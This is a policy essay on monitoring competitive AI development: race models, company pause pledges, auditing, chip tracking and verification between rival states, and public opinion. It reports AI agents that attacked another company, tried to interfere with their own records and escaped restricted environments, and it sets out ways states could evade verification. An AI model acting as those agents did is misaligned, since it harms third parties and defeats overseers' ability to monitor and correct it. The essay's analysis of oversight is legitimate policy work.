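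People may not behave like the players in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of volunteers choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one and gave a larger immediate payoff. It also raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

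Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. Players took unsafe options about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis of data from 338 players, the researchers found that the odds of a player choosing the unsafe option were nearly twice as high if their opponent had just done so, other things equal. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

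Patterns found after the planned tests have failed need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a careless AI company endangers other people. Not all theorists expect the laggard to be the reckless one. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models competition between states, finds that a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

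### Who should receive the data

This suggests separating information about how careful companies are from information about how far ahead they are. If the experiment is right, a company that sees its rivals taking precautions is more likely to take its own, so companies and the public should probably learn whether each developer tests its models, reviews AI-written code and repairs the faults that examiners find. Capability scores of unreleased models, and how fast they are improving, are riskier to share with rivals, so they should go to a government body and to auditors who must keep them confidential. The methods behind these figures can stay on the company's premises.

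The race model's finding that information can increase risk does not apply to a regulator in the same way, because no player in the model can set rules for the others. A regulator that learns that two companies are nearly level can tighten supervision of both, whereas the companies can only respond by speeding up.

With so few frontier developers, even the industry-wide figures that Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest publishing could reveal a lot about individual companies. Suppose three companies report how much of their research AI does, and the published average is 40%. A company whose own share is 20% can work out that the other two average 50%. Publishing ranges, or waiting six months to publish, would give competitors less information, but it would also make the figures less useful as an early warning.

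A public alarm has the same drawback, because every company would learn from it that a rival may be pulling ahead. An authority that raised one would need to be ready to impose restrictions the same day, before the other companies sped up.

Companies should share information about faults more widely than any other kind. While testing its defences in September, OpenAI found and reported a security flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool widely used on the internet. Brotli's developers released updated versions, so OpenAI's competitors could protect themselves too. OpenAI revealed nothing about how it trains its models. RAND, a research organisation, drew a related conclusion from its model of racing, in which incentives favour acceleration until competitors have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the global risks.

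### Whether companies keep their promises to pause

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy containing this promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The race model predicts something very similar. In the earlier example, companies A and B have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If A publicly promises never to let its safety fall below 0.8, its score can be no higher than 0.7. B can beat that with a safety level just under 0.5, and it wins with about a 50% chance of disaster. That is lower than the 70% chance without the promise, but A has lost the race, which in this example it considers as bad as a disaster. A company with a lead of 1 or more could keep the same promise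 and still win. Anthropic's new policy comes close to what a self-interested company would do in the model, which is to be cautious when caution wouldn't lose it the race.

That is fairly strong evidence that competition weakens companies' promises. Yet within months both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their training, although neither had a commanding lead.

OpenAI announced in August, after the Hugging Face attack, that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Its post *Path to Astra* says that on 28 August it restarted the largest of its paused training runs. Anthropic disclosed a pause at the end of August, but it is less clear when the last of its paused training resumed. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) notes that the company had earlier said it would not need to pause if people followed its safety guardrails.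 Both pauses followed incidents that embarrassed the companies and exposed them to lawsuits, so commercial self-interest could explain the pauses as well as any promise could.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they succeeded through flaws that the company says it has fixed. But OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks anyone relying on its public statements could have believed that its most advanced training was still paused.

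Anthropic's delay of its next model is the best evidence that a company can hold back under competitive pressure. Amodei says no incident prompted it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work that advances the frontier to safety projects, which is a bigger sacrifice than leaving chips idle. Anthropic had listed on the Nasdaq in November, and its shares had fallen below the offer price the week before Amodei announced the delay. The pause is still in effect as of early December, and according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

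Anthropic chose a 14-day wait between models instead of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends. UNN also sees this as a sign of pressure from investors, who want new models quickly.

Competition has not stopped companies from pausing, but it seems to limit how long they pause and what they commit to in advance. The three pauses that followed incidents lasted days or weeks. The February change concerned a harder case, in which a company would have to stay paused while a rival overtook it, and nothing since has tested that. In every case the company chose which training the pause covered, when to stop and when to tell the public, and an outsider could not have told a complete pause from a partial one.

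### What the Hugging Face incident shows about detection

National Law Review reports that OpenAI detected its agents' attack on another company only after one of the targets had begun tracking it. According to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI had the technical means to watch its own agents, yet it took nine days from the first intrusion to identify them as the probable source.

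Outside investigators could reconstruct a great deal about the attack once OpenAI let them in. In its August report, METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged by the agents, and estimated that about 700 of the 1,200 agents had joined the attack. AI agents leave records that human workers do not, which is a real help to auditors, but less of one if the agents can interfere with the records, as these tried to do. The investigation also began after the attack, and with OpenAI's consent.

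Hugging Face, the outsider that raised the alarm, was a victim. It could watch its own systems and had a strong reason to do so. If a company's AI systems were quietly doubling the speed of its research, nobody outside would be harmed at first, so no outsider would have a break-in to investigate. Even victims can miss what happens to them. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and presumably some of them hadn't noticed it.

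If the developer can overlook an attack for days, its reports will sometimes be wrong even when it is honest. An outside examiner therefore needs access to the raw logs as well as the developer's summary.

### Making the reports trustworthy

The companies' best objection to monitoring is that openness helps competitors, but they could report to the government confidentially. American law already makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority, and it lets agencies withhold them from people who request government records. A bigger risk is that an official who knows these secrets will leave to work for a rival developer. Congress could impose a waiting period before such moves, though that would make it harder for the government to recruit experts, who can earn far more at the companies. Confidentiality also means that fewer people can spot a false report.

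Employees are the people most likely to spot an intelligence explosion. A 2016 federal law protects anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law. But a company could automate its research and lose track of what its AI systems were doing without breaking any law, so an employee who revealed this might not be protected. California's SB 53 goes further by protecting employees who report a catastrophic danger. Elsewhere, requiring companies to report to the government would help whistleblowers, because a false report would be a breach of the law that they could reveal.

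Whistleblowing will probably become less reliable as companies automate their research, because fewer people will be involved and each may see a smaller part of the work. Many will also own shares that lose value if they speak up. AI systems are not yet a substitute for human whistleblowers. National Law Review notes that none of the agents in the OpenAI test alerted a researcher.

Auditors face a milder form of the same conflict. An auditor that depends on a company for fees, or even just for access, has a reason to be lenient. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For about half the factories studied, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund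 and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they inspected then polluted less.

A levy on all large AI developers could fund auditors in the same way. Repeating their measurements would be harder, because a second inspector can repeat a chimney reading with the same instrument but cannot as easily re-measure whether people understand a company's research. Two teams could at least examine the same sample of logs without seeing each other's conclusions.

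Changing auditors every few years would stop them from growing too close to one company, but rotation is more awkward in this industry than in most. An auditor who moves from one developer to another knows ideas worth hundreds of millions of dollars and may accidentally pass them on. Few people can do the work, too. It would be safer to rotate the individuals in charge and give each a break before they examine a competitor.

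Penalties have to be large because detection is uncertain. The FRONTIER Act's fines reach $1 million a day. Suppose a company conceals a research breakthrough for 100 days and has a 10% chance of getting caught. The expected fine is at most $10 million, while the head start could easily be worth $500 million. Even if the chance of detection rose to 50%, the expected fine would be at most $50 million, and concealment would still be very profitable. Fines that grew with a company's revenue would deter more.

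Personal responsibility might be an even stronger deterrent. National Law Review proposes that companies name a senior person who answers for each highly autonomous system and has the power to pause it, as brokerage firms must name the supervisors of their trading algorithms. After the Enron scandal, Congress required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts and made knowingly certifying false ones punishable by prison. Requiring similar certification of reports about automated research would give at least one powerful person a reason to ask where the numbers came from. The offence should be limited to knowing falsehoods, because if executives risked prison for honest estimates that turned out wrong, their lawyers would keep estimates out of the reports.

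Imposing the same duties on all large developers addresses the problem that defeated Anthropic's old pledge. In the earlier example, company A lost the race when it alone promised a safety level of at least 0.8. If the law requires both companies to meet that level, B cannot score more than 0.4. A can then take every precaution, score 0.5 and still win, and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to zero.

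In the same example, if nobody checks, B could secretly lower its safety to just under 0.7, beat A's score of 0.5 and win, with a chance of disaster slightly above 30%. Cheating is more rewarding when competitors are honest, because a small cut in safety is enough to overtake them. Examiners would therefore have to inspect every large developer about equally often, including those that have never had an incident.

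## Whether rival states can check on one another

A government can order companies on its territory to admit inspectors, but nobody can order the United States or China to do so. An agreement between them to slow or stop automated AI research would therefore depend on what each allowed the other to see. Each would have reason to suspect the other of cheating, because a state that kept going while its rival paused might gain a lasting lead.

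### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

States seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though doing so would save both sides money. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Inspectors have to see enough to be confident that a state is complying, but what they see may also help their own government attack that state or overtake it. If one side needs more inspection than the other can safely allow, they cannot reach an agreement even when both want one.

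Checks between rival states can go badly wrong, as they did in Iraq in the 1990s. While United Nations inspectors searched the country for banned weapons, American intelligence used the inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services. This gave Iraq a reason to obstruct the inspectors even where it had no banned weapons to hide, and obstructing them made it look guilty.

Checking on nuclear missiles put fewer secrets at risk, because states could count silos by satellite without learning how to build the missiles inside. With AI, the evidence an inspector needs is often the information that has to stay secret. To confirm how a company trained a model, the inspector may need the code, the data and the model itself, and a government that copied the model could start using it almost at once.

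Carl Shulman raised the question for AI in a 2009 conference paper, *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions*. The winner of a race might gain a decisive advantage, which makes it tempting to cheat on an agreement. But a badly designed system could be a disaster for the winner too, so rivals share an interest in caution. Shulman suggested that AI systems that both sides trusted might one day help enforce an agreement.

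Under many current proposals, a machine would examine a state's secrets and reveal very little to people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a small computing cluster that two states would secure together. The inspecting state would supply and guard the chips so it could trust the results. The inspected state would control the room around them and everything that left it. The cluster could test the inspected state's models and release only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail".

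### Four ways to cheat

Baker and colleagues consider rules for work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months. A state could break such a rule in four ways:

- It could lie about what a declared job was.
- It could describe a forbidden job honestly and hope that inspectors missed the problem.
- It could run an undeclared job in a data centre that inspectors knew about.
- It could run the job in a data centre that they did not know about.

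A state that cheated sensibly would choose the method least likely to be detected. If inspectors had a 90% chance of detecting each of the first three methods and a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the overall chance of catching such a state would be about 20%, because it would choose the data centre.

Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, while Iraq pursued a weapons programme elsewhere. The agency has since gained wider powers, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines its methods one by one for lessons about AI. Unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, which is fairly stable, the computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could keep any particular capability out of reach forever. They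 would use it to watch the most advanced systems, so that governments had time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread.

The table sets out the main methods, most of them from Baker and colleagues' survey.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from factory to disposal | Chips that have gone missing | Chips sold before tracking began, or made in secret | Feasible for new chips, slow for old ones |
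| Satellite images and other remote sensing | Large data centres | Small or disguised sites, and what any site is doing | Available now |
| Re-running parts of declared jobs | False accounts of those jobs | Undeclared jobs and skilful forgeries | Needs more research |
| Power meters and other sensors | Large undeclared jobs at known sites | Jobs small enough to pass as measurement error | Needs more research, but could fit existing chips |
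| Taps on the cables between chips | Data traffic that does not match the declared job | Work that never crosses a tapped cable | Needs new devices that both sides trust |
| Security features inside chips | Which code and data a chip used | Potentially anything, if someone hacks the features | Limited versions on sale, probably too weak against a state |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Projects with a few loyal staff | Could start soon |
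| Intelligence agencies | Any violation they can penetrate | Whatever a state hides well | In use now |

### Where the chips are

Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement that would halt the largest training runs. They would begin by tracking AI chips. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could record them as they leave the factory. Finding those already sold would require company reports, sales records, data on electricity use, informants and inspections at short notice.

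Inspectors could detect missing chips by checking a random sample instead of every chip, though this works only for chips on the register. Suppose a state has registered a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them to a hidden site. An inspector who picked 300 serial numbers at random and asked to see those chips would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one that was missing.

A state can gather some evidence about a rival's AI development without its permission, using what *Verification methods for international AI agreements* calls "national technical means", the Cold War term for satellites and similar tools. Fist and colleagues want American intelligence agencies to use satellite and infrared images, intercepted communications, human sources and supply-chain records to find where foreign rivals keep large numbers of chips. But training may not always require large sites.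 Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume as a precaution that developers will learn to spread a training run over many places with little loss of efficiency. If so, inspectors would have to cover small data centres too.

American export controls already allow some checking, because a company that applies for a licence has to reveal its customer. According to Lau and colleagues, licensing records show that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the H200, the most advanced chip that China may buy. Licensing records therefore show how many chips were approved, which can differ greatly from the number in use.

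Chips can also reach users who do not appear in the records. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Commerce agents investigated it for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case moved to the Justice Department. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its trade blacklist. A week earlier it had issued a rule against a simpler route, in which Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

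Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. One way is to time a chip's reply to a computer at a known place. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of that computer. The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported chips, and members of Congress want to add parts of it to this year's defence bill.

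Using chip sales to monitor China conflicts with using them to hold China back. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thinks that industry is probably many years behind. But the more chips China makes for itself, the less can be learned about its computing power from American sales records, and a treaty would have to provide access to Chinese factories to make up for the lost information.

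### What the chips are doing

Knowing where the chips are does not show what research runs on them. Two data centres of the same size could look identical from space even if one was being used to answer customers' questions and the other to design a new model.

Inspectors can check what a developer says about a training run by repeating parts of the run. The developer saves records at many points during training, and the inspectors rerun a few randomly chosen stretches on chips they trust. If the results roughly match, the developer probably did what it declared. Fist and colleagues compare this to a tax audit, which deters people even though nobody examines every receipt. A state might still invent code and data that pass a partial check, and researchers are working on tests to catch such forgeries.

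Inspectors also need to know that the declared jobs account for all the work the chips did. Sensors could measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals and compare them with what those jobs should produce. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and the sensors are accurate to within 5%. An undeclared job could then use the equivalent of 5,000 chips undetected, which Baker and colleagues define as large-scale work.

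A tap on the cables between chips gives more detail. It logs a random sample of the data passing through, and trusted computers then compare the sample with the declared job. Neither state would want its rival's device inside a military data centre, so both would have to approve the design, scan the finished devices for hidden parts and limit what they could transmit.

Chips could give states the clearest view of each other's computing by signing a certificate of the code and data they had used. Some of the technology exists, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. But individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and a state would have far more money, as well as physical possession of the hardware. Fixing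 a hardware flaw could mean replacing the chips, and Baker and colleagues calculate that four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Even perfect certificates would not settle the hardest question, which is whether a site's models are doing AI research. The certificates could show that the site was only running existing models, not training new ones. But AI agents that do research are also existing models being run, so, as with power meters, someone would still have to read the records to tell research from customer service. Fist and colleagues say it may be impossible, even in principle, to verify compliance with a rule that permits further training only if it makes a model safer.

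Fist and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector might help, an idea close to Shulman's. A trusted system would read the confidential records, report only whether the state had kept the agreement, and then erase its memory. The inspected state would try to fool the system with specially prepared text, as users already do with chatbots, and Fist and colleagues expect a continuing contest between the state and the inspector.

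Most of the methods in the table are also too coarse to monitor experiments that use only a few dozen chips. Such experiments may be enough for much of the research if they predict results at larger scale.

### People and intelligence agencies

Staff can sometimes tell inspectors what the instruments cannot detect. A researcher knows whether a project is meant to improve a product or build its successor, and a secret effort on thousands of chips would need many people to stay silent. Baker and colleagues propose narrow whistleblower programmes, in which staff report violations privately to the inspectors. Informants would need protection from governments that punish them, and that protection would be especially hard to guarantee in China.

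Interviews give inspectors another chance to detect cheating, since people who have to support the same false story may contradict one another. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection might help but warn that governments could abuse it.

Intelligence agencies can look for hidden data centres without an agreement between states. Fist and colleagues recommend a joint American intelligence effort aimed at China's AI industry, covering regulators, company executives, research leaders and computer systems. Such intelligence could warn Washington, but it might not convince anyone else, because agencies rarely show how they know something. Agencies can also be wrong. In 2002 American intelligence concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States invaded the following year and found no stockpiles of these weapons and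 no revived nuclear programme.

### How soon reliable checks could exist

Harack and colleagues rate several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them today and after five years of serious effort. States could already verify that they were pooling resources for a shared purpose. They could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but Harack and colleagues think they could within five years. For an international system to detect and respond to AI emergencies, the rating is "no" today and "maybe" after five years. Detailed rules for AI weapons get the lowest rating, because verification would require armed forces to expose sensitive equipment that is constantly on the move.

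One of their schemes for data centres needs simple monitoring hardware at each site and a jointly verified data centre to analyse the results confidentially. Baker and colleagues are similarly hopeful about the long run, but expect that states could get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

Five years may be too long, since Paul Christiano sees a high risk that AI systems will be beyond human control within three. A hurried agreement would have to rely on spies, informants and inspectors with physical access to the chips, as Scher and colleagues' plan does at first. A state worried about its secrets would find the inspectors hardest to accept, so the technology matters most for making an agreement tolerable.

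Fist and colleagues propose an AI Verification Consortium to speed up the work. CAISI and industry would lead it jointly, and philanthropists would provide part of the funding. The consortium would set goals, give grants and provide hardware on which researchers could try to break one another's designs. A single rack of advanced AI servers can cost over $3 million and a good test cluster tens of millions, more than most research groups can afford.

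The consortium would also run a contest in which each team gets a small cluster and signs mock agreements with the others about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for breaking the agreements undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. This matters because many verification methods, including power meters, may work well only until somebody tries to defeat them.

The consortium's largest project would be to build a fully verifiable data centre, to test whether all the parts work together on advanced models at a reasonable cost. Intelligence agencies would try to evade its checks. One precedent is Project Vela, in which the Pentagon's research agency developed ways to detect Soviet nuclear tests and so check compliance with the 1963 test ban treaty.

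Fist and colleagues admit that foreign governments may distrust technology developed under American leadership, but they would accept that risk to save time. China would presumably want to examine the designs before installing anything, though, and the later it joined, the longer that examination would delay an agreement.

### Sabotage as an alternative to agreement

Some strategists would rely on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argue that a state making a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin by spying and secretly tampering with training runs, then launch cyberattacks on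 data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. The threat is meant to deter states from racing ahead, so that their rivals never have to carry it out.

Deterrence requires no treaty and very little trust. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that states make it more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate, and by building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

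A state can only stop a rival's dangerous project in time if it knows about it. Harack and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot reliably learn the details of another state's computing without its cooperation. A software-driven intelligence explosion would be particularly hard to detect. A research programme becomes dangerous gradually, without an event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch, and its own staff may disagree about when it has become dangerous. A government afraid of noticing too late might attack a harmless project.

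Sabotage may also gain little time. A bomb can destroy a data centre, but copies of the model and the methods behind it would survive elsewhere. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges, and Iran soon replaced them. The attack did not start a war, which suggests that covert sabotage can stay limited. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas a missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power.

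Threats and agreements can work together. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, cyberattacks and military strikes among the possible responses to a serious violation, and hope that the threat alone would deter one. Inspections would make such threats less dangerous by giving both sides better evidence of whether a violation had occurred.

AI systems could themselves trigger a crisis by accident. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have believed for nine days, until OpenAI identified the agents, that the United States had started to sabotage its research.

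### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have begun to prepare for such accidents. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other.

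The two governments used different names for the talks. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", and it called the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported that month in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. This is mostly a difference in wording, but a treaty that limited superintelligence would need both governments to mean the same thing by the word.

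Experts expected little from the next round. According to the American broadcaster VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic aim was to start a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

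The American government promised somewhat more. On 10 November Bessent said that the talks in Shenzhen, China, would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that both sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

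Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for an hour on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved. This would go further than the November 2024 agreement, in which Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

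China's account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xinhua described a proposal by Xi, whereas Bessent described a commitment by both leaders. Neither account, as reported, mentions an exchange of testing methods or a rule for when to use the incident channel.

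The military commitment would also be one of the hardest to check. It resembles the rules for AI weapons that Harack and colleagues consider least verifiable, and an officer could arguably satisfy it by looking at an AI system's plan for two seconds before approving it. The commitment is useful as a statement of what both governments consider unacceptable, but it does not limit automated research.

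The incident channel could be more useful in the near term because it doesn't require either side to inspect the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel would probably be used if an AI agent broke into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says both leaders should be told quickly about incidents involving nuclear command systems.

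Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side and assign technical staff to the work. The United States has no general federal requirement for companies to report such incidents. If an incident like July's happened again, the US government might be unable to tell China about it until the company responsible chose to report it.

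Fist and colleagues would use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

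## Whether public awareness makes good oversight more likely

The United States still has no general federal law that requires companies to report serious AI incidents. Many people who want such laws believe legislators will pass them only if voters care about the subject. Others fear that frightened voters would demand bad laws, or that publicity would speed up the race to develop AI.

### Hibbard's case for public control

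In "Public Education and Control", a chapter of *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard warned that intelligent machines might serve a small group of people, or themselves. He thought the machines would promote everyone's happiness only if the public understood the issues and took control of their design.

In May 2003, Hibbard challenged the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a nonprofit that expected any regulation by Congress to be unworkable. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) argued that the most powerful AI would run on computers costing billions of dollars and that the owners would choose its goals. Companies would choose profit, and governments would choose political or military power. He believed that only a strong public movement could make governments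 force these owners to protect everyone else. He also wanted an agency to monitor AI development.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2003), replying for the institute in an email thread called *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, thought Hibbard feared the wrong thing. Few people want to destroy the world, he argued, but somebody might do it by accident, by using enormous computing power to build an AI without understanding it. In his view, anyone who knew how to give an AI chosen values could also give it fair ones, so the public would have little to vote on. He knew of no rules that would keep a project safe unless its researchers understood the problem well enough to have written the rules themselves.

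He challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would help, and Hibbard offered a draft. Any learning machine capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second would have to start with human happiness as its only goal, and would recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. The government could build all such machines itself or license private projects, with inspectors embedded in the design teams. Informants and special features in chips would help expose illegal projects, and treaties would extend the system abroad.

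Yudkowsky objected that this rule would seem to work until the AI was strong enough to satisfy it by filling the world with tiny mannequins that looked happy. Hibbard answered that a truly intelligent machine would learn that human happiness depends on things like family, health and freedom. Yudkowsky also considered Congress dangerous because it could not grasp how little it knew.

Hibbard's technical rule has aged badly. Two H100 chips running at half their peak speed would reach his threshold, and he later moved beyond recognising happiness from expressions. The institutions he proposed have held up much better, since embedded inspectors, licences and chip tracking all appear in current proposals. Yudkowsky's institute now wants governments to enforce a worldwide halt, which is far more political than anything Hibbard asked for. The exchange suggests that a public movement can sensibly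 demand an inspectorate but would be a poor judge of what makes an AI safe.

### What awareness could achieve

One argument for public awareness applies whether or not awareness improves oversight. An intelligence explosion would affect everyone, so people have a right to a say in whether companies risk one. Hibbard wrote that anyone who respects people enough to want safe AI for them should also respect them enough to seek their consent. This is a good argument against secrecy, but it doesn't establish what people should choose.

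The political argument is that legislators act when voters care. Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, claimed that the popular will decides policy on issues that engage the public, and that lobbyists usually decide the rest. Some evidence supports the claim about lobbyists. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared opinion polls with the outcomes of 1,779 proposed changes in American policy between 1981 and 2002. Once they accounted for the wishes of the affluent and of organised interest groups, the average citizen's opinion made almost no difference. But their list included many proposals that few people would base a vote on, so Hibbard could still be right about issues that voters care about.

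An informed public could also discourage broken promises, if people have some way to punish those who break them. Voters can do this to politicians, as they did in November when Piqua, Ohio, recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a Meta data centre, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026). The public has no such power over the head of an AI company. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it did not reverse the change after newspapers reported it. Publicity probably works better on a company when customers, staff or regulators are ready to act on it.

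Early debate may also produce better rules than those written in an emergency. Congress passed the Patriot Act, a long and complicated surveillance law, within seven weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks, which left little time to study it. Hibbard, in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, draws a similar lesson from genetically modified crops, citing the geneticist Craig Venter's view that too little transparency and regulation, along with irrational opposition, had crippled the field. If Venter was right, even a company that cared only about its business should want the public involved early.

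### How publicity could backfire

A warning that AI could give someone overwhelming power may encourage ambitious people to build it. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that he thought Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known critic of AI development, had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in the subject, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. This one remark is weak evidence, but warnings could plausibly have had this effect when few investors took human-level AI seriously. The effect is probably much smaller now, because the leading companies and governments already know what they could gain from it. The greater danger today is news of a specific breakthrough, which rivals could act on at once.

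Alarm could also produce crude rules. In 2003 Hibbard cited nuclear power as a technology the public had controlled, since Americans had decided through democratic politics to stop building new plants. A critic could use the same example against him, because American utilities burned coal instead, and coal pollution has killed far more Americans than nuclear accidents have. High construction costs also did much to stop the plants, so voters were only partly responsible.

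Companies may use warnings as promotion, because describing a product as dangerous can also make it sound powerful. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse, and some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. President Trump is also suspicious of the industry's recent warnings. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them.

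One way to judge a warning is by what the person giving it sacrifices. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, of gambling with people's lives, an accusation that does little to promote either company. A chief executive who writes an essay about future dangers sacrifices much less, unless the company also gives something up. A detailed account of a company's own failures is more believable than a general warning about how capable its next model will be.

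### What polls show

Polls on superintelligence show strong opposition to it. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, commissioned YouGov to survey 1,118 Americans in early September 2023. According to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*, 63% of voters said that regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal to temporarily pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. In the results, published on 9 September 2026, 68% were in favour and 25% against, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

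Both organisations have political aims, and respondents can easily agree to a proposal they have just heard described. A week later, CBS News and YouGov asked 2,051 adults more general questions about AI, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. A person could consistently want to ban superintelligence and keep developing ordinary AI, but pausing all advanced systems while staying ahead of China would be difficult. Many respondents have probably never had to choose between a pause and staying ahead.

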